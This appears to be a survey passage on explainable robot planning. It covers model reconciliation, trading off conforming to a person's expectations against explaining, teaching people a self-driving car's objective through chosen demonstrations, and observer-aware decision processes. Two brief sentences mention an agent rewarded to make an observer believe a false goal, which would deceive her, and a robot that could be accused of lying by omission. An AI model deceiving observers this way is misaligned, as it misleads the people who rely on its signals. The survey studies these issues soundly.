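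A small explanation can also stop working when the observer learns more. The Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. An observer who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive off and put the block down. When it tucks in its arm before driving, telling her that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain why. If she later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso, but doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso too, she expects a separate crouching action. The robot's plan doesn't include one, so it looks wrong to her again.

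To prevent this, the robot can look for a minimally monotonic explanation, the smallest one that no further corrections can invalidate. In the Fetch example, it consists of two facts: tucking the arm lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso.

Even when the robot's plan is better than the commander thought possible, the robot may have to explain more than the fact that makes the plan work. Suppose it has found an 8-step route through a gap in a collapsed wall. If it tells her only about the gap, she may combine the gap with a passage that she wrongly believes is open and come up with a 6-step route. The robot then also has to tell her that the passage is blocked.

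### How the search grows

As with the warehouse robot's messages, each additional difference doubles the number of sets, so 20 differences give 1,048,576 sets. But here each set needs its own run of the planner, not just a label for every transition. At one second per run, checking them all would take about 12 days.

Checking the smallest sets first avoids most of this work when the explanation is short. If two corrections out of 20 are enough, the robot has to check at most 211 sets: the empty set, 20 single corrections and 190 pairs. If ten corrections are needed, it may have to check up to 616,666.

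The published search also first tries corrections that concern an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the observer currently expects. In the example with three differences, she first expects the robot to use the corridor, so the robot tries correcting her belief about it. She then expects the side passage, so the robot adds a correction about that and finds the answer without considering the storeroom. It has checked three sets of corrections, including the empty set. This shortcut cannot miss the smallest explanation, because any incomplete explanation is missing at least one correction that concerns one of those two plans.

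Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on three standard planning problems: stacking blocks, running a Mars rover and delivering packages. They created the human's model by deleting random conditions and effects from the robot's actions. When the two models had ten differences, the smallest explanations corrected two or three of them for the blocks and one or two for the rover. In the package problems, the models had five differences, and the smallest explanations corrected four or five of them.

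Prioritizing relevant corrections reduced the search time by 29% to 66% in the blocks problems. In the rover and package problems it saved less than 10%, and sometimes nothing, probably because nearly all the differences there concerned actions in the robot's plan, so the robot had little to postpone.

Search times rose steeply with the number of differences. In one blocks problem, the search took 18 seconds for three differences, 109 for five, 600 for seven and almost two hours for ten. In another problem, ten differences took only 48 seconds. A robot in a collapsing building could easily find ten changes to its map, and the commander is unlikely to wait two hours for an explanation.

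Monotonic explanations usually took even longer to find. The search starts from M_R and removes corrections as long as the plan stays optimal. If removing a set of corrections makes the plan suboptimal, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. In four blocks problems with ten differences, this left 32 to 128 of the 1,024 models to examine. Even so, the search took 5 to 18 minutes on the blocks problems and 34 to 63 minutes on the rover problems.

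Chakraborti and colleagues also tried replacing the test for the lowest-cost plan with quicker checks. The robot's plan must work in the corrected model, and each of its actions must contribute to a later one. In addition, either its cost must have fallen or the plan the observer expected must no longer work. In the blocks and rover problems, these checks gave explanations of the same size as the exact search in about the same time. In two of the package problems, they took 36 seconds instead of 95 to 100, but they returned three corrections when the exact search had shown that a complete explanation needed at least five, so the observer would still have seen a better plan.

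### Conforming, explaining or a bit of both

So far the robot has chosen its plan first and its explanation afterwards. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, choose the two together, using an algorithm that later became known as MEGA*. Among the plans that the observer would expect after some set of corrections, it looks for the one with the lowest value of

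number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan in M_R

The extra cost is the plan's cost minus the cost of the robot's lowest-cost plan. A high α favours the robot's own best plan, the opposite of its effect in the labelling planner's formula.

In the demonstration, a Fetch robot has to photograph part of a damaged building, and the route the commander expects is blocked. The robot's best route uses two passages that opened when walls collapsed. For this route to make sense to her, the robot has to tell her about both passages and the blockage. If it instead clears some rubble and takes a route closer to the one she expects, it only has to tell her about the blockage. This saves two corrections, so the robot will do it if α times the extra cost is less than 2. Even with α at 0, it has to make one correction, because it cannot carry out the plan she expects.

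On the maps in the user study, the robot's lowest-cost plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections on average. Plans that matched the human's expectation averaged 16 and needed no corrections, while compromise plans averaged 8.5 and needed one. If these averages described three options for a single task, the totals would be 2.5 for the lowest-cost plan, 10.5α for the expected plan and 1 + 3α for the compromise. The robot would conform fully if α were below about 0.13, compromise if α were between 0.13 and 0.5, and explain everything if α were above 0.5.

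In another example, an upgrade lets a Mars rover carry all its samples at once. A Martian who learned the old model by spying on the rover still expects it to collect, report and drop samples before it takes a picture. The rover can meet that expectation by carrying out six actions where one would be enough, or it can explain itself, which may take up to six corrections to the Martian's model.

MEGA* can find shorter explanations than model reconciliation alone because it can choose between equally good plans. If two detours both take 20 steps, it picks the one that needs less explaining. It also searches only once per task and can then recalculate the totals for any other value of α. But the search is no faster. In tests with the rover and a robot bartender, it took between 1 and 45 seconds with two differences, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes with ten.

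Counting corrections treats each one as an equal burden. That may be reasonable for a robot with a weak radio link, but the commander presumably finds "the corridor is blocked" easier to take in than a new rule about when the robot has to crouch. The formula could give corrections different weights, though someone would have to determine them.

### How people explain and judge plans

A later paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tested these ideas with students. In the first study, 22 people took the robot's place. Each saw 12 plans on an accurate map, and a teammate's faulty map, and marked the corrections they thought would show the teammate that each plan was correct and optimal.

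Most of the 12 people given no other instruction passed on all the differences. The ten who had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations. So people can produce the same explanations as the search, but they seem to prefer telling everything when the list is short. Participants also agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the cost of the plan with that of particular alternatives. Others left out facts that a teammate could infer from watching. For example, anyone who sees the robot pass through a supposedly blocked corridor can tell that it was clear.

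In the second study, 27 people took the commander's place and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations usually judged the plan correctly, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

This shows that people can use such corrections. It is weaker evidence of how much the corrections helped, because no group judged the same surprising plans without being able to ask. The published counts are also hard to reconcile with the design, since 27 people with 12 maps each make 324 cases, but the paper lists 447.

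People asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was already optimal on their own map. This is the most awkward result for the theory, because according to the model they needed no explanation. They did ask less often than for the other plans, so conforming helped. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed the requests to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of finding the best route by eye. The scoring could explain many of the requests, since a wrong answer left a player 70 points worse off than a right one. Giving up 5 points for an explanation therefore made sense if it raised the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. Some participants asked far more readily than others, which suggests that a robot should learn a separate α for each person.

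A deeper problem is that the search assumes the human can plan as well as the robot. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, a survey by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), separates two reasons why someone may doubt a good plan: she may have a different model, or she may have the right model but be unable to work out what follows from it. More facts about the building don't help in the second case. The robot has to show her the reasoning, for example by working out how much worse an alternative she suggests would be.

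### Uncertain, shared and simplified models

If the robot isn't sure what the commander believes, it can mark the doubtful entries in its estimate and attach a probability to each. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati) treats such an estimate as the set of complete models it allows, one of which is hers. It measures an explanation's robustness by the total probability of the models in which the explanation works.

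In the earlier example of the blocked corridor and side passage, suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the commander already knows about the side passage. Telling her only about the corridor has a robustness of 0.7. Telling her about both raises the robustness to 1, but there is a 70% chance that she will hear something she already knows.

In Chakraborti and colleagues' example, the robot is unsure about four entries, which gives 16 possible models. It finds a single set of three corrections that works for all of them. At least one is redundant, because the commander already knows that the robot needs its hands to clear rubble. The robot can avoid redundant corrections by asking her first and explaining only if her answer shows she needs it. Each answer also halves the number of possible models. They note that a robot that asks such questions to say less could be accused of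 lying by omission.

The robot can represent all 16 models by two extreme ones, so it does not need to plan in each separately. In one, actions are as easy as they could be, and in the other they are as hard as they could be. If a plan works in the harder model and is optimal in the easier one, it is optimal in every model in between.

The same method can produce one explanation for several people. In another example, a commander outside the building and a colleague inside it have different maps. The robot finds three corrections that make its plan optimal on both maps. Only the colleague needs to be told one of them, that a certain path is clear, so the commander hears a fact she already knows. Explaining the plan to each person separately would avoid this, but it could leave the two teammates with inconsistent accounts of the plan.

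Merging observers in this way can make the problem harder, because the robot treats every point they disagree on as doubtful. If two people disagree on three points, they hold only two models, but the merged estimate covers eight possible combinations of beliefs. The explanation then has to work for all eight, including the six that nobody holds, so it may be longer.

Simplified models suit observers who think about the task in less detail than the robot does. The commander may have no false beliefs about the building but not consider the robot's battery. The robot arranges simplifications of its own model in a lattice, where each step removes one kind of fact. If she asks why it did not take the stairs, the robot can infer that her model lacks whatever rules the stairs out. It then adds facts back until her alternative fails, perhaps by telling her that the climb would drain the battery.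 The robot needs to know much less about M_h in advance, but it assumes that her model is its own model with parts missing.

### Where the commander's model comes from

The main objection is that the robot needs M_h before it can start. In their first paper on model reconciliation, Chakraborti and colleagues assume that M_h is known and written in PDDL, like M_R. They say that in practice the robot would have to learn it, perhaps in another form and at another level of detail. Their tests could not show what happens when the robot's estimate of M_h is wrong, because the researchers made the simulated humans' models themselves and supplied the maps that participants used.

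If the robot's estimate of the commander's beliefs is wrong, its explanation can fail without the robot detecting it. Suppose the commander also believes there is a service tunnel that the robot doesn't know about. The robot corrects her about the corridor and the side passage, calculates that she now expects the detour, and explains nothing further, although she is still wondering about the tunnel.

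One reply is that the robot often has good grounds for its estimate, such as the original map or, as Kulkarni and colleagues point out, the established routines of a factory or household. The methods for uncertain models also help, since the robot only has to know which entries are in doubt. But neither helps with the tunnel, because it isn't on any list of doubtful entries until the commander mentions it.

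A commander who does not think in the robot's terms is harder to deal with. If she believes that the robot is "nervous", the robot cannot represent or correct that belief. Sreedharan and colleagues describe systems that learn to translate their internal representations into terms agreed with people. That would help the robot put its own facts into the commander's words, but it might not help with beliefs of hers that have no counterpart in the robot's model.

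*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) avoids much of the difficulty by relying on the user to ask questions. It treats a question such as "Why didn't you use the corridor?" as an extra constraint on the robot's planning problem. The robot can plan again under that constraint and show the commander the result. It needs no estimate of M_h for this, but without one it cannot predict which plans will surprise her, so it has to wait for her to ask.

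Recent work uses language models to supply the missing information. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot knows its user's model, since describing that model in full would burden the user. Its language model predicts how the user's model differs from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's own data, such as its list of objects. This removes most of the work of acquiring M_h. But the robot then has no explicit M_h to plan with, so it cannot check by planning that its correction will make the user expect its actions.

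The methods above also treat the robot's map as correct whenever the commander disagrees with it. That is a mistake if the commander has just heard by radio that a crew has cleared the corridor. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that neither side has a complete model and allows either to start a conversation about a mismatch. The robot keeps its own model in PDDL and uses a language model to process the dialogue. This seems closer to how a rescue team works, although the robot also has to decide when to believe the commander over its own sensors.

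Other recent papers question what an explanation has to achieve. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) gives a logical account in which an agent needs to explain when the user's theory implies that a sequence of actions will achieve a goal and the agent's theory does not. On that account, the robot can explain why the commander's plan would fail without proving that its own plan is the best.

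*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that combine separate choices with continuous change, such as a robot that picks a route while its battery drains. No algorithm can find the optimal plan for every such system, so the original search cannot always run its central test. The paper also questions whether explanations need optimal plans. A robot could show only that its plan works and is better than the alternative the commander has in mind. If she asks about the corridor, the robot then needs to make only one correction, and it can leave out the side passage until she asks about that.

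## Simulating how people infer a robot car's objective

The rescue robot and its commander disagreed about facts, such as whether a corridor was open. A passenger in a self-driving car may agree with the car about every fact on the road but still not know what it will do, because she doesn't know how it weighs safety against speed. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a car that has to change lanes quickly before a right turn and suddenly brakes to merge behind another car. This may frighten a passenger unless she knows that the car is defensive and so expects it.

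Passengers learn a car's driving style by riding in it, but this can take a long time because much of its driving reveals little. On an empty road, aggressive and defensive cars both stay in their lane at the speed limit. Huang and colleagues want to shorten this with a training phase in which the car shows the passenger a few revealing situations. The car chooses these situations by predicting what the passenger will conclude from each.

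The car could instead tell her its objective, which is a list of numbers. But Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people may find it hard to predict behaviour from such numbers, particularly if there are many or they measure something vague, such as aggressiveness.

### Inverse reinforcement learning with the roles swapped

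Huang and colleagues' simulated car scores each possible path on five features: how close it comes to another car, how hard it accelerates or brakes, how far it departs from its initial speed, how much it turns and how far it is from its goal. Each feature has a weight, and the car takes the path with the best weighted total. These weights are its objective. The researchers assume that the viewer already knows which features matter, so the weights are the only part of M_R she doesn't know.

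Given a path, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the weights under which that path would have been the best choice. Engineers usually use IRL to let a robot learn what a person wants by watching her. Huang and colleagues swap the roles, so that the person infers the car's weights and the car simulates her inference.

The simulated viewer assigns a probability to each of many candidate objectives. She updates these by Bayes' rule after each demonstration, as the commander did with the robot's possible goals. The demonstrations are meant to make her final probability for the car's real objective as high as possible. The car adds one demonstration at a time, always the one that raises this probability most, and stops after ten or when no other demonstration would raise it.

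The car chooses only the situation and then drives as its real objective requires, without exaggerating to make a point. Two experiments in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found that people, by contrast, change how they do a task when they mean to teach it. Even standard IRL programs learned better from these demonstrations than from ordinary performance.

### Exact and approximate viewers

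To run this calculation, the car needs P(demonstration | objective), which is how likely the viewer thinks the car would be to drive this way if it had a given objective. The simplest assumption is that she calculates exactly, giving a path a probability of 1 if no other path would score better under that objective and 0 otherwise. She then rules out an objective for good if she sees a single path that is even slightly worse than the best one under that objective.

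Real people cannot do this because they don't see the car's exact coordinates and cannot always tell the best path from one that is almost as good. Huang and colleagues therefore defined approximate viewers, who compare the path they see with the path the car would have taken under each candidate objective. These viewers differ in how they measure the distance between the two paths and how they use that distance to judge each objective.

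A "deterministic" viewer rules out an objective if the distance exceeds a fixed tolerance, and otherwise does not penalize it. A "probabilistic" viewer multiplies the objective's probability by exp(−λ × distance), so a mismatch makes the objective less likely but never rules it out. A larger λ penalizes mismatches more heavily.

There are three ways to measure distance. The reward-based distance is how much worse the observed path scores than the best path under the candidate's weights. The Euclidean distance is how far apart the two paths are on average at the same moments. The strategy-based distance depends only on the type of manoeuvre, so merging ahead of another car counts as the same whether the gap is wide or narrow.

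Suppose a moderate car would slightly prefer merging behind to merging ahead, and the viewer sees the car merge ahead. She still considers the car moderate if she compares the two paths by reward, since their rewards are close, but not if she compares them by Euclidean distance, since they are far apart.

This gives five approximate viewers rather than six, because two paths with different strategies are infinitely far apart, and both the deterministic and the probabilistic viewer then rule the objective out. The exact viewer is a deterministic, reward-based viewer with a tolerance of zero. The probabilistic, reward-based viewer is mathematically the same as a common noisy-rational model in IRL, but that model attributes the errors to the demonstrator, while here the car drives perfectly and the person watching makes the errors.

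### Three objectives and two demonstrations

An invented example shows how the choice of viewer changes what the car demonstrates. Suppose the car is bold, and the viewer initially thinks the car is equally likely to be bold, moderate or cautious. The car can show her one of two lane changes.

The first is on an open road, where all three kinds of car would drive almost identically. The bold car's path is on average 0.2 metres from the moderate car's and 0.3 metres from the cautious car's. The second is a tight merge. Bold and moderate cars would follow the same path into the one gap ahead of another car, while a cautious car would brake and merge behind, on average 20 metres from their path.

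| Simulated viewer | Probability of "bold" after the open road | Probability of "bold" after the tight merge | What the car shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 50% | open road |
| Euclidean, deterministic, tolerance of 1 metre | 33% | 50% | tight merge |
| Euclidean, probabilistic, λ = 1 per metre | 39% | 50% | tight merge |

The exact viewer notices that the car is 20 or 30 centimetres away from where a moderate or cautious car would be, and rules both out. A viewer with a tolerance of 1 metre sees no difference, so she learns nothing. If the car assumes an exact viewer but the viewer is tolerant, it will show her the open road, calculate that she now knows its objective, and stop teaching. If it assumes a tolerant viewer, it will show her the tight merge and then look for another situation that distinguishes a bold car from a moderate one.

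Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' simulation, the car chose only one of 21,216 possible driving situations when it assumed an exact viewer. Every other candidate objective would have produced an at least slightly different path in that situation, so one demonstration was enough to rule them all out.

### Testing the viewers on people

Each situation had three lanes and one other car. In some, the robot car had to merge into the other car's lane, either ahead of it or behind it. In others, the robot car came up behind the other car and could follow or pass, or the other car was close behind and the robot car could speed up or move over. In the rest, the robot car could reach its goal without interacting with the other car. The robot car's objective did not make it overly cautious about other cars.

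Huang and colleagues first tested the demonstrations on simulated viewers. The exact viewer learned the objective perfectly from every set, even a random one, so if people reasoned exactly, it would hardly matter what the car showed them. The other viewers learned very little from the random set.

The researchers then recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into six groups. One group saw the demonstration chosen for the exact viewer, and each of the other five saw the demonstrations chosen for one of the approximate viewers. The researchers excluded 30 people who could not identify the car's two possible goals afterwards, leaving 161.

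The test used six new situations, covering both manoeuvres in each of the three kinds of situation where the cars interact. For each one, participants saw four possible paths, two for each manoeuvre. They picked the path that best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They gained that many points if they were right and lost that many if they were wrong. Someone who guessed at random with a confidence of 4 every time would average −2 points per situation, because three in four guesses would be wrong.

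The group shown demonstrations chosen for a Euclidean, deterministic viewer scored highest, significantly above the group whose demonstrations were chosen for an exact viewer (p = 0.025). Most of the groups for other approximate viewers scored little better than the exact group, even though they saw more demonstrations. Among the distance measures, Euclidean did best and reward-based did worst, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Whether the viewer was assumed to rule objectives out or only consider them less likely made no significant difference.

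The number of demonstrations did not explain the scores either (correlation 0.03). Huang and colleagues suggest that people still consider an objective possible when the car's path resembles the one that objective would produce, rather than when the path would score well under that objective. They also suggest that the strategy-based distance is too coarse, because people notice how close the car gets to other cars even when the manoeuvre is the same.

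The exact viewer calculates more precisely, but it is a less faithful model of a person because it relies on differences that people can't see and comparisons that they can't make. The approximate model doesn't need much more computation. Both models need the best path for every candidate objective in every situation, which would be about 2.1 million paths for 100 candidates. The approximate model then only has to measure how far apart the paths are. Finding out which approximation to use took the most effort, because it required a study with people.

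In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017), who also worked on the car, makes a similar point about interaction in general. A robot could in principle treat its interaction with a person as a game and solve it completely, but Dragan argues that this would take far too much computation and would still be a poor model of how people make everyday decisions.

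The evidence for the Euclidean viewer is not strong, however. Huang and colleagues compared it with the exact viewer after finding it the best of five. A standard correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01. Each viewer also produced only one set of demonstrations, so the study compared six sets of clips, and one of them may have been good by luck. All six sets taught the same objective, so the results might differ for a timid car.

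The researchers also didn't measure how much difference between paths people tolerate. They expected people to need several examples, so for each viewer they chose the tolerance or λ that led the car to show the largest number of distinct demonstrations, provided that the demonstrations after the first still raised the probability of the real objective by at least 0.1.

A follow-up tested whether the car needed to choose its demonstrations at all. Another 33 people watched the car in eight randomly chosen situations, and the researchers kept data from 28 of them. The researchers generated 1,000 random sets and used one of median informativeness to avoid an unusually good or bad set. The Euclidean, deterministic group scored higher than this random group, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The exact group seemed to do worse than the random group, so a car with the wrong model of its viewer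 may teach less than a car with no model. However, the exact group also saw only one demonstration, compared with eight for the random group.

### How people extrapolate

Huang and colleagues then looked at which test questions people got wrong. People tended to do well on a manoeuvre if they had seen an example of it, but if they had seen only the opposite manoeuvre, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For example, someone who had watched the car merge ahead tended to think it would always do so.

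To measure this, the researchers counted how many examples people had seen of the manoeuvre in each test question. If there were none, they counted examples of the opposite manoeuvre as negative. The correlation between this count and the scores was very high, at 0.83, but the researchers devised the measure after noticing the pattern, and it uses group averages, which hide the variation between individuals.

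This is a problem for the approximate viewers as well as the exact one. In all these models, a demonstration of the car's real driving can never lower the probability a viewer assigns to its real objective. A demonstration could still worsen a viewer's prediction for a particular situation by ruling out a wrong objective that happened to give the right answer there, but that seems unlikely to explain such a strong pattern.

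As a remedy, the researchers added a rule. Once no further demonstration would noticeably improve the simulated viewer's belief, the car keeps giving demonstrations until it has shown every manoeuvre. They tested the rule on 63 new people and kept the results of 53. People scored significantly higher than the random group when the rule was combined with the best approximate viewer (p = 0.049), but not when it was combined with otherwise random situations (p = 0.159).

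These results are also fragile. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for testing several hypotheses, and even a small correction would make the result with a p-value of 0.049 non-significant. They report a p-value of 0.07 for the overall effect of covering every manoeuvre, with a test statistic of 1.82. They label this an F statistic, which would give a p-value of about 0.18, but the reported 0.07 would be correct if it were a t statistic.

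The rule came from people's mistakes, not from any of the simulated viewers, which suggests that the viewers lack something important. Huang and colleagues conclude that IRL alone does not capture how people extrapolate from examples. They suggest that people may copy what they have seen without inferring an objective, or may use more features than the car does. People may also reason in two stages, first predicting the manoeuvre and then the exact path. In that case, they would need an example of each manoeuvre before fine differences between paths could help them. Lage and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, took up the first possibility by developing a way to choose examples for viewers who learn by imitation.

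### Choosing the next demonstration from what the viewer has learned

Huang and colleagues' car starts with a sample of candidate objectives and then only adjusts their probabilities. It cannot add a candidate later, even if none is close to what the viewer has in mind. Lee and colleagues' robot avoids this problem by drawing new candidates after each demonstration from all the objectives the viewer could still believe.

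Their main example is a delivery robot that loses 1 point for each action and 3 points for driving through mud. In the first demonstration, it takes a detour of two extra actions to avoid some mud. The viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two actions, but it might be much larger, so she may expect the robot to take a four-action detour as well. The robot would actually drive through the mud, because losing 3 points is better than losing 4. This makes a good second demonstration because it contradicts her expectation and shows that the penalty for mud is no larger than the penalty for four actions.

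Standard IRL would miss this, because it compares the robot's path only with paths that change one action and then continue as well as possible. Some of those paths make no sense to a person. In one, the robot avoids the mud and then drives through it later, which no objective in this task would lead it to do.

Lee and colleagues compared the two methods with 216 people on three grid tasks, and excluded four outliers. Everyone saw the same number of demonstrations, and by the end every set had narrowed down the possible objectives to the same extent. Participants then predicted the robot's path in 18 new situations. With demonstrations chosen to contradict their expectations, they got 83% of easy tests and 44% of hard tests right, compared with 90% and 37% for the older method. Overall there was no significant difference, and people found the new demonstrations more mentally demanding.

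On easy tests, people who saw demonstrations about all the features from the beginning got 75% right, while those who learned about the features gradually got 91%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations differed too much from what people expected. The robot always chose a highly informative demonstration and assumed, without checking, that the viewer had absorbed it.

The same study gives better evidence that the model of the viewer was accurate. Lee and colleagues used the model to predict how difficult each test would be, rating a test as hard if few of the objectives a viewer might still believe in would give the right answer. On average, people got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. This crude estimate, which assumed that people had learned only whether each weight was positive or negative, was enough to predict where they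 would go wrong. When the robot used a more detailed model to teach, people's overall scores did not improve.

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) adds the missing check by having the robot test the viewer after each lesson. The robot updates its estimate of what she believes from her answers as well as from the demonstrations. It keeps this estimate as a particle filter, a large sample of possible objectives with a weight for each. After each demonstration or wrong answer, the robot treats all the objectives that fit it as equally likely and reduces the weight of the others, more so the further they are from fitting. This combines the two ways Huang and colleagues' viewers responded to a mismatch. The robot resets its estimate if an answer strongly contradicts it.

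The researchers recruited 206 people, excluded two and divided the rest into three equal groups. They measured regret, which is how much worse a participant's predicted path would score than the robot's real one. Regret averaged 0.42 among people who saw a fixed series of demonstrations, and 0.29 among those who also took tests and saw the correct answers to the ones they failed. It averaged 0.24 in the third group, which also received extra demonstrations and tests that the robot chose using its running estimate. That is 43% lower than with the fixed series (p = 0.027), although the typical number of demonstrations and tests was the same.

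Most of the benefit came in the harder of the two tasks, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. People in the third group rated their own understanding no higher than the others did, so a robot relying on those ratings would have missed the improvement.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the running estimate. If the averages are accurate, tests and corrections alone produced nearly three quarters of it, though the middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. No group received extra demonstrations chosen without the estimate, so the study cannot separate the value of choosing demonstrations well from the value of giving people another chance to learn. The setting is also favourable because the robot can stop and ask questions, whereas a robot at work may have to plan its next move while an observer's beliefs are changing.

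*PPS*, by Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, presents a system that asks the user a series of questions to find out how she understands the agent, then chooses examples to suit her.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, showed every participant the same demonstrations, which Lee and colleagues had already selected with the particle filter. One group also corrected wrong paths based on the most common mistakes of earlier participants. Choosing paths this way requires data on past viewers but no running estimate of the current one. A second group explained their own predictions, and a third did neither. With only 39 participants, Narayan found no significant differences between the groups in how well they predicted the robot's behaviour, either immediately or a day or so later.

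The written explanations are more informative because they bear on Huang and colleagues' doubts about IRL. Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 mostly wrote about the costs and rewards of different features, as IRL assumes, and only two mostly referred to copying earlier examples. The other eight mostly restated the task, described how confident or confused they were, or wrote something else. People who wrote about costs and rewards also tended to predict the robot's path better. These results suggest that few people simply copy earlier examples, at least in small grid tasks. But participants wrote the explanations to justify their answers, and may have reached those answers another way.

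## Planning while the observer's belief changes: observer-aware decision processes

A car that teaches its passenger before a ride can choose which situations to show her, but a car approaching a crosswalk cannot, because the pedestrian forms a belief about it from whatever it does next. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) uses the crosswalk case to introduce the observer-aware Markov decision process (OAMDP). The quickest plan is to approach at speed and brake late, but the pedestrian may fear the car will not stop. Slowing down earlier takes longer but reassures her.

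### Types, beliefs and rewards

An OAMDP has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, plus a set of types, which are the observer's possible hypotheses about the agent. In the crosswalk problem, the two types are a car that is aware of the pedestrian and a car that is not. A function B takes the history so far and returns the probability the observer assigns to each type. The reward for an action can depend on these probabilities as well as on the state.

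The agent plans as though B, the observer model, were correct. The crosswalk problem is small, with 1,705 combinations of the car's 31 positions and five speeds and the pedestrian's 11 positions. At each step, the car can change its speed by up to two units, and the pedestrian moves forward with a probability of 90%. An aware car plans with a 1,000-point penalty for a collision, while an unaware car plans with no penalty. To convince the observer as strongly as possible that it is aware, the car brakes immediately and keeps braking until it stops.

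In a second version, the pedestrian is far enough from the crosswalk that the car doesn't need to slow down, and the types are "close" and "far". The most convincing behaviour is to accelerate, because a car that would soon have to stop would gain little by speeding up. The best signal therefore depends on which hypotheses the observer is considering.

### The softmax observer

Miura and Zilberstein take their simulated observer from a 2009 study by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, who found that people's ratings of an agent's possible goals correlated well with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. To simulate the observer, the agent first solves one planning problem for each type. The solution gives each action in each state a value, Q, which is the total reward an agent of that type can expect if it takes the action now and acts optimally afterwards.

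The observer expects the agent to choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). This softmax policy is a noisy-rational model in which a higher temperature τ makes the choices more random.

Suppose that an agent can go left or right, and that the observer thinks goals A and B equally likely. If its goal is B, both directions are equally good, so she expects it to go left with a probability of 0.5. If its goal is A, going left is better by 1.4 points. With τ = 1, left is then e^1.4, or about four times, as likely as right, which gives it a probability of 0.8. The agent goes left, and she updates her belief:

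P(A) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.615

After a second such step:

P(A) = (0.8 × 0.615) / (0.8 × 0.615 + 0.5 × 0.385) = 0.719

Each step multiplies the odds of A by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. A third step would bring her belief in A to 0.80 and a fifth to 0.91, so each later step raises it by less.

The same ratio occurs in one of Miura and Zilberstein's tests, a maze where the agent can stay put or move in any of eight directions. The agent first moves south with a probability of about 0.08 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. Both are low because south is a detour, and a worse one on the way to B. If the observer could see which way the agent tried to move, her belief in A would again rise from 0.5 to about 0.615. But she sees only where the agent ends up, and it veers to each side 15% of the time, so she has to add up the probabilities of all the ways it could have got there.

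### Legibility, explicability and predictability as rewards

An agent is legible if its behaviour reveals its goal. In an OAMDP, the reward for legibility can be minus the distance between the observer's belief and complete certainty about the true goal. In the example with two goals, this distance falls from 0.71 to 0.54 after the first step and to 0.40 after the second. The agent collects this reward at every step, so it gains more by convincing the observer early.

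A legible agent will accept a less efficient plan to make its goal clearer to the observer. In another test, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell either "ARMS" or "RAMS", and its real goal is "ARMS". The most efficient first move is to unstack the S, but an agent spelling "RAMS" could do the same. The most legible policy instead starts by putting the R on top of the A, which would waste effort if the goal were "RAMS".

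For explicability, Miura and Zilberstein add a type for an agent that acts at random. The reward is the negative of the probability that the observer assigns to this type, so an agent is explicable as long as it seems to have some purpose. Zhang and colleagues had much the same aim, but their rover learned from people's tags which actions seem purposeful.

Adding the random type can cancel out the benefit of a legible detour. Suppose that the observer in the maze can see the attempted moves and at first thinks goal A, goal B and random behaviour equally likely. A random agent goes south 11% of the time, which is more often than an agent with either goal does. After a step south, the observer's belief in B falls from 33% to 21%, but her belief in the random type rises from 33% to 46%, and her belief in A stays at about 33%. When Miura and Zilberstein reward legibility and explicability together,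 the agent takes a smaller detour.

Under the simplest definition of predictability, the most efficient route is the most predictable one, so the agent can ignore the observer's beliefs and maximise its ordinary reward. A stricter definition measures how well the observer can guess the rest of the route after seeing the beginning. This needs a separate type for every possible route, so nine actions over five steps require 59,049 types.

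Other rewards produce less cooperative behaviour. An agent rewarded when the observer believes in a false goal will try to deceive her, and one rewarded when she is uncertain may do nothing. A robot rewarded for showing that it can lift an awkward block may pick it up repeatedly, unless the designer also rewards it for being explicable.

### Why beliefs make planning harder

In an OAMDP, unlike an ordinary MDP, the best way to continue from a given place can depend on how the agent got there. If the agent arrives after two steps that favour A, the observer is 72% sure of its goal. If it arrives by a route that is equally likely under both goals, she is still at 50%, and a detour to convince her may be worthwhile. Standard methods such as value iteration therefore do not work, because they store only one value for each state.

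If the observer updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the agent can plan using only the current state and her current belief, rather than the whole history. This greatly reduces what the agent has to consider, since nine actions give about 3.5 billion sequences of ten steps, although her belief can still take infinitely many values.

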